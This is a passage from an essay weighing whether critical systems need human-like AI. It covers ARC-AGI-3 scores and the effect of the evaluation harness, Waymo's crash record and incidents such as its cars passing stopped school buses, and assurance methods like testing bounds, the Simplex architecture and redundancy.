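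Cătărău-Cotutiu, Mondragón and Alonso (2023), in *AIGenC*, propose an agent that would depend less on such a list. It would search its memory for a concept that fits the new situation and, if none fits well enough, blend old concepts into a new one. The design is theoretical and draws on psychological accounts of creativity, yet they also call it a fallacy to infer human-like strategies from human-like performance. They wrote that artificial agents mostly couldn't carry what they had learned into significantly different settings, but the best-known test of that claim has since changed dramatically.

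### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each puzzle during the test, and OpenAI's early reasoning models then scored much higher.

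ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original set. The foundation suspects that developers' training data later covered both sets densely. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC color code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or given it the code.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan. AI systems receive the grid as text and are told that they are playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels that build on each other. There are 25 public games and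 110 private ones, half of which are used to test commercial models. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score rewards learning with few actions. If a person needs $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the system needs $a_l$, then a system that completes $k$ of $n$ levels scores roughly

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

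Using fewer actions than the human figure on one level can make up for a few extra actions on another, but it can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed. A system that completes three of five levels with twice the human number of actions scores $(1+2+3)\times 0.25/15 = 10\%$. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a system won 60% of the games.

The claim that people solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished every level of each game. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and it revised or dropped any game that fewer than two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten participants solved one public game, but only six of twelve solved another. The human baseline $h_l$ is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who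 got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method makes a figure well below 100% quite plausible.

### Under 1% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

At release, the best model scored 0.5%. Within six months, the best score was more than a hundred times higher.

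| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the private test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

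A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness matters. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also lost its earliest moves. When OpenAI turned on the two missing settings, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score also depended on the harness. With its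 reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also criticizes comparisons, including its own, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because they mix the two harnesses.

ARC Prize defended its harness as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to use the 62.7% score when comparing models. The 99.9% score seems fairer when comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their plan after every move. It also describes the kind of product a customer would install. But a safety engineer should worry that a memory setting can account for 37 points. Someone who approves a model because it scored 99.9%, then connects it through a different harness, has installed a much weaker system even though the model's parameters are the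 same.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from either harness. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Results* doesn't specify which harness was used, and its entry for GPT-6 is close to the adapter score, so these figures shouldn't be added to the series from 0.5% to 62.7%.

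### Efficiency and abstraction

In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches up to February 2026. They found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that AI has "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization". They listed learning through interaction among the unsolved problems.

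Later results contradict this as a claim about AI in general. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the drop between the two has almost disappeared. The survey's third figure, 13% for ARC-AGI-3, was always weak evidence because it came from a small network tested on a handful of games in a 2025 trial, while the other figures came from Claude Opus 4.6.

Weaker models still show the pattern. Reflection's Beam 1.0 falls from 74% to 23.5% between the two sets of puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% and 81.7% on the puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. The fall therefore looks more like a stage that the strongest systems have passed than a fixed limit. Inkling's scores also show that a high score on still puzzles is weak evidence that a system can explore.

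Whether AI learns as efficiently as people depends on the measure. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize hoped that the games would allow the first formal comparison of the two, and it admits that it expected people to keep needing fewer actions. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so the survey is out of date by that measure.

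Machines still cost more than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Neither figure includes the cost of what the system or the testers had learned beforehand. Vahdati and colleagues point out that the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Practice on large numbers of invented games could raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. The private games reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

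The evidence about abstraction is more suggestive. Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how mechanisms interacted and what order moves had to follow. A model's notes don't prove how it chose its moves, but it is hard to explain by memory or blind search how Astra used fewer actions than people on games it hadn't seen before. Vahdati and colleagues do seem right that trying, checking and revising during the test are important. The gain from keeping Astra's reasoning between moves fits that view.

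### From games to critical systems

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". If that is right, the results remove one argument against AI in critical systems, that machines can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works from a little experience. They also give some support to the capability reading, because a machine that handles novelty well appears to do so by building something like a causal model.

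But the games mainly test working out the rules and adapting to them. They hardly test whether a system can detect that its situation is new, because every game is new and the start of each one makes that clear. They test safety even less, because a player can learn what an object does by walking into it and at worst lose a life or restart a level. Action counts penalize wasted moves but count harmless and reckless moves the same. Opening an unlabelled valve is the quickest way to find out what it does, so a system trained to explore efficiently could be worse in a chemical plant than a timid one.

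Nothing in the games moves until the player acts, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while its crew thinks. ARC Prize itself says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Perception is also simpler, since the player receives the exact grid, while a real camera may have snow on its lens. Even so, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes results on the games to perception more than to planning. It also compares commercial models, which have network access and no time limit, with entries in the public competition, which run offline on one graphics processor. A vehicle that loses its connection in a tunnel is closer to the conditions of the public competition.

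The number of games also limits the conclusion. If the 55 games were a random sample of similar games, a system that won them all could still fail at up to about 5% of such games, at 95% confidence. That failure rate would be far too high for an aircraft, even if real emergencies resembled the games.

An engineer could still use this ability without letting the system experiment on the real plant. When the system detects something unusual, it could hand control to a simple fallback that keeps the plant in a safe state, and test its explanations in a simulator. If the simulator doesn't model whatever has changed, the system has to learn from the plant itself, one cautious action at a time.

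## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis already meet unfamiliar situations on real streets, where mistakes cannot be undone. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars do a critical job without learning as people do. They rely on trained networks, stored maps, lidar and rules, and a car that makes a mistake will keep driving the same way unless engineers change its software or instructions.

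When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a query to a remote assistant, an employee who provides information or advice. The safety record therefore reflects how the cars perform with some human help. Cummings's version of the capability reading allows for such help.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

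| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

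The top row of the table is based on about three Waymo crashes, where average human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, which is still a large improvement.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), separate analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found the cars safer than human drivers.

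The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, estimated that driverless Waymos were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). This difference is smaller than the 82% but doesn't contradict it, because the institute also counted crashes that injured nobody.

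Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarizes a study of insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. There were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the advantage. The study isn't fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

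Much less is known about deaths. Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. A Brookings researcher told The Texas Tribune that driverless cars' fatality rate "is already much lower", which is a stronger claim than Waymo makes. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating past crashes by human drivers can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

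### Who are the human drivers?

To calculate the human rate, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

$$b = \sum_a w_a\,\frac{C_a}{M_a}$$

Here $w_a$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $a$, $C_a$ the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes there, and $M_a$ the miles people drove. The weights matter because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cities get hardly any snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in snow.

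About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74%.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since they have nobody inside to be hurt. In Jang's comparison of crash types, 52% of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes involving empty cars, compared with 44% when the driverless car had passengers. If the empty cars had led to injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would be roughly 56% higher, but still about 72% below the human rate. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off were also 82% rarer than for human drivers.

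The largest reservation is that the human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. The performance reading sets a higher standard, that of a competent person. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver for its own tests, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### Which crashes become rarer

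Waymo's figures for injury crashes show where the improvement comes from. The second column gives the number of these crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
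| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Jang addressed the same question by comparing the mix of crash types. This doesn't require mileage, so the study could include companies that don't publish it, though most of the driverless crashes were still Waymo's. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written crash reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the two for 2021 to 2024.

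Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough for a police report. For crashes in which a vehicle turned across oncoming traffic, it was between 23% and 46% of the human share. The finding about turning is less certain because the companies' reports have no separate field that could be used to fully check how the model sorted these crashes.

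In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit the car in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Driverless cars may contribute to some of the crashes in which they are hit if they brake more abruptly than people expect. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was stopped in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human drivers.

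A machine that always watches the road, keeps to the speed limit and never drinks should produce roughly this pattern. Jang didn't test what caused it, but little of it seems to depend on handling novel situations. Most of the cars' safety may come from doing ordinary driving very consistently, the kind of task Cummings expected machines to do well.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Schools in Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars drove past such a bus six times from May to November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 cases between the start of the school year and November 20. Its letter to Waymo,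 *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software includes a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

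This fault probably doesn't explain every case. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the first on September 25. But the schools had recorded about twice as many violations, and Atlanta's count began in May.

Waymo sent a software fix to its fleet between November 5 and 17. Five of Austin's 19 cases happened after Waymo reassured the district in a November 5 letter, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman asks what should make a company suspend operations once it has proof that its software is breaking a road rule. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

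In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. The district offered to help with more testing. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a parking lot, where the district had provided seven buses from different manufacturers. There were two or three more violations after the tests.

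Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026 and 25 by early March. Atlanta's had reached nine by January, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that another Waymo passed a bus in Austin on March 25 while children were boarding.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the agency acted because most of the incidents happened after November 2025. Most of the cases counted by the two school districts came earlier, so the agency must be including others. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, but more than seven months without a citation still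 suggests progress.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo accounts for well under 1% of them. To compare the rates, we would need to know how often Waymo's cars and other drivers meet a stopped bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers commit this violation, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

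Travis Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is partly unfair because one program drives the whole fleet, which covered about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take almost 170 years to cover that distance. But Pickford has identified a real difference, because a new driver who has just got a ticket for passing a school bus knows what to do at the next one, even if it is a different model with different lights.

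The cars seem not to have understood why the bus had stopped. Anyone who knows that children are getting off can tell that the bus driver doesn't want the car to move out of the way. This is a simple case of what Lake and colleagues call intuitive psychology. Waymo's software has a counterpart, a component that predicts what other road users intend to do, and the fault appeared when engineers changed it.

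Waymo added a rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking it. It also made other changes and probably used the data from the parking lot. If Waymo's account is right, these eventually worked, but the March 25 violation came more than four months after the first correction. Nobody outside the company can tell which change made the difference.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

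On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

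Six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without hitting anyone. The driverless car had done better than the other five until a person gave it the wrong answer. It had also detected that it might be at the limit of its competence and alerted a person, as Bieger and Thórisson require.

The car had no way to weigh the assistant's answer against what its own cameras showed. An attentive driver at the scene could have seen the flashing lights and would probably have questioned a passenger who told her to go. The assistant was in a worse position, answering a single question about a street in another state. Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people badly placed to take over seems to apply here, although the preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant got it wrong. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies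 use remote assistance.

Waymo could prevent this error by requiring the cameras and the assistant to agree before a car passes a bus. But any extra check makes cars wait longer, and long waits were the problem a few weeks earlier.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was right. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

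A short calculation shows how such a system can work well for years and then seize up. Suppose that $N$ cars each drive for $T$ minutes between questions, and that the staff can answer $s$ questions a minute between them. If questions arrive faster than that, the average wait settles at

$$W = \frac{N}{s} - T$$

Waymo hasn't published its own figures, so this example uses invented ones. If a fleet has 1,000 cars and its staff can answer 50 questions a minute, there is no backlog when each car asks once every two hours. If a blackout makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the wait becomes 1,000/50 − 10 = 10 minutes, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment. The staff can easily handle ordinary questions because they come at different times, but a blackout affects every car at once.

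In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have lengthened the delays, and notes that some Waymos were blocking others. He also says that a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help, as no human driver would, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. He calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, so the blackout wasn't strictly a novel situation.

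The cars recognized the dark signals and had the rule for handling them, but they didn't infer, as a person would after passing three in a row, that the power was out and the next signal would probably be dark too. A causal model with one hidden cause, the power cut, would have been enough to prevent most of the cars' questions. Individual drivers would have done better than a car waiting for an answer, though people also struggled that day, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's remedy was to tell the whole fleet when there is a power cut, so people now supply the inference for the cars.

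### Floodwater and closed freeways

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

So the car had detected the hazard but didn't act safely under uncertainty. A cautious driver who can't tell how deep the water is will stop, because she knows a car can float or stall. But many drivers misjudge floods, so it is less clear than with the school buses that an average person would have done better.

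Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This immediate fix narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars no longer needed the missing ability, without adding data or improving their reasoning. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles, and in May it was still developing a permanent remedy.

Waymo did the same in June, when it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones. Lake and colleagues had named unusual construction zones as a place where human-like reasoning should help most. A human driver who sees cones and parked diggers understands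 that the road is closed, even if the layout is new to her.

### Safer on average, worse at easy things

All of this is compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes. An average adds up every kind of situation, and rare ones hardly affect it:

$$R = \sum_k f_k\, p_k\, h_k$$

Here $f_k$ is how often situation $k$ comes up per million miles, $p_k$ is the chance of handling it wrongly, and $h_k$ is the chance that the mistake injures someone. Suppose that a car meets 100 stopped school buses per million miles, that the machine illegally passes 1% of them and a careful novice 0.1%, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. The machine is then ten times as likely as the novice to make this mistake. But the mistake adds only 0.0001 injury crashes per million miles, while in all other situations the machine has about 3.1 fewer than human drivers. Crash tables would not reveal the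 problem, but a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would illegally pass two school buses a week, which would alarm parents.

Crash rates also leave out bad driving that hurts nobody. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Crash rates include that collision, even though an attentive driver might not have avoided it either. They don't include a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, or the Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on March 1. A police officer moved that car within two minutes, and officials said the delay made little difference, but a similar delay might matter in another emergency.

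A per-mile average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all on the same day, as they did in the blackout, when the city most needed clear streets.

### What each side can claim

Waymo's record gives considerable support to safety engineers who doubt that AI needs to be human-like. In the places where Waymo operates, its cars injure far fewer people than average drivers do, without learning from their own mistakes as people do. This is strong evidence against Cummings's claim that a critical system containing a neural network will never work as promised unless it reasons top-down as humans do, at least if the promise is fewer injuries. When the cars failed, Waymo responded with rules, extra information and tighter limits on where they drive, and didn't need to build a machine that thinks like a person.

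Those who want human-like AI can answer that the cars failed where their argument predicts. The cars lacked knowledge of why a bus stops, of the single cause behind many dark signals, and of what deep water does to a car. Each time, people at a desk in Michigan or in an engineering office noticed the gap and did the reasoning. On this view, the system's human-like reasoning comes from people outside the car, who may answer late or wrongly. The cars also fail to meet the performance reading if a competent driver would have stopped for the bus.

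Neither side can safely apply the 82% to a new city or to the next version of the software. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang notes that more than 90% of the miles studied came from three metropolitan areas, and that each software release can change the risk abruptly. Waymo's August 2025 release abruptly changed the risk around school buses. In Atlanta and Austin, the people who watch the bus cameras were among the first to notice.

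## Can a critical system be made safe without human-like learning and reasoning?

Railway signals have kept trains apart since the nineteenth century without learning or reasoning. Engineers divide the line into sections and run a weak electric current through the rails of each one. When a train enters a section, its wheels and axles short the current, a relay drops, and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop, so the most likely faults stop trains instead of letting them collide. People trust autopilots for similar reasons. An autopilot that holds a height moves the controls according to the difference between the measured and chosen heights, so engineers can calculate its response to any reading.

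In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) extend this approach to AI. They assume that learned components will sometimes fail, and surround them with simpler systems that engineers can understand. Other researchers try to make the learned component itself trustworthy through better training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a self-driving car needs some of both, because the systems that guard the car also have to perceive the road.

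### What testing can prove

Testing a system for long enough might seem to make understanding it unnecessary. If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. An engineer who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

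Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the service life of an aircraft type. For a modern airliner, this means about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the simpler rule that after $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is about 50–50. Their figure is therefore one billion hours, or around 115,000 years, which is no more feasible.

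The same calculation works for road deaths per mile. Americans have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. The last column below is for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025.

| Rate to rule out, per billion miles | Miles needed without a death | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (roughly the human rate) | 300 million | 3 years |
| 1 | 3 billion | 29 years |
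| 0.1 | 30 billion | 290 years |

Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 300 million required in the first row, even if nobody had died. A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same mileage was enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes.

The public may insist on one of the lower rows of the table. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that making cars ten times safer would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

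Aircraft computers meet the billion-hour standard, but engineers don't show this by testing alone. They also examine the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. Suppose this leaves them 95% confident that there are no faults. A system without faults never fails, so the tests only have to address the 5% chance that faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work showing that $n$ hours without a failure then justify confidence in about $10n$ more. If the copies sold in the first year will run for a total of 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough, and ten copies could complete that in six weeks. A first year without failures then justifies confidence in a longer second year. The 95% is a judgement, though, and early customers bear more risk than later ones.

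Such confidence would be hard to claim for a large neural network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that failures in learned models are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect model. The National Academies point out that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet. They call the gap between that rate and what critical subsystems need "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone." The comparison is loose, because a car's cameras take many pictures a second and one wrong label rarely causes a crash. But it explains why safety engineers look for ways to use a component they can't fully trust.

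### Choosing where the machine works

The simplest safeguard is often to remove the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares its route with other traffic, but may not if it has its own isolated track. The Las Vegas shuttle would never have met a reversing truck on such a track. They also describe a drone that is safe while it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and steer it back, whatever the AI does.

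A narrow operational design domain works less well when the machine can't control its surroundings. A car approved only for dry roads has to notice when it starts to rain, and it still has to get its passengers somewhere safe. The system that detects the edge of the domain therefore needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain into smaller pieces, each with its own simple safeguard. In traffic, this might be radar with emergency braking, and on a motorway, a camera that looks further ahead and slows the car. They think a simple detector could identify which situation the car is in, but they haven't shown this.

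### A simple controller that can take over

If the hazard can't be removed, engineers can let a learned controller run the system and keep a simpler one ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this design, called Simplex, as a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

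Suppose that a car is heading towards a stationary object at distance $D$ and speed $v$. A monitor checks the distance several times a second. Let $\tau$ be the longest time that can pass between one successful check and the brakes taking hold after the next check fails. In that time, the learned controller might accelerate at up to $a$. The safe controller can then brake at $b$. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only while

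$$D > v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, even if the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can. The third is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, with $\tau = 0.3$ seconds, $a = 3$ m/s² and $b = 7$ m/s², the sum is 4.2 + 0.1 + 15.6, or about 20 metres. If the car is further away than that, the monitor can safely wait for the next check. If it is closer, the safe controller brakes and the car stops in time.

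This guarantee holds regardless of how the learned controller works, and the monitor needs no training data. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) expresses the general requirement as $EB(S) \subseteq S$, where $S$ is the set of safe states and $EB$ is emergency braking. Braking that begins in a safe state must keep the car in a safe state.

The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. On a wet road, $b$ might be 3.5 m/s², and the car would need about 36 metres to stop. If the monitor still used 20 metres, the car could hit the object at 38 km/h. A child who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead is already inside the stopping distance. The only protection is to slow down beforehand because a child might be there, which is a simple case of top-down reasoning. Engineers can write a rule to slow down beside parked vans, but only after someone has thought of that danger.

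The monitor also needs $D$, and obtaining it is the hardest part in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that can measure what they need by conventional means, like the drone's, from guards that depend on learned perception. If the car's perception misses a pedestrian and the guard uses the same data, the guard will miss her too.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a vehicle again and later as a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the car never correctly predicted where she was heading. A safeguard that slowed the car for any solid object near its path might have saved her without having to classify her.

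Simple guards can also be too crude. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but whose emergency system detects an obstruction and brakes hard. They would add a middle layer that also treats the box as an unknown object but changes lanes early. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions.

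*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification while complete proofs about realistic learned systems remain out of reach. This seems right for hazards with a simple safe response, such as stopping or staying inside a fence. Simplex helps much less when the safe response depends on the situation.

### Redundancy and shared failures

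Engineers have long protected equipment against failure by installing more than one copy. If each of two systems fails once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands. But if 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, they fail together about once in a million demands, or 100 times as often.

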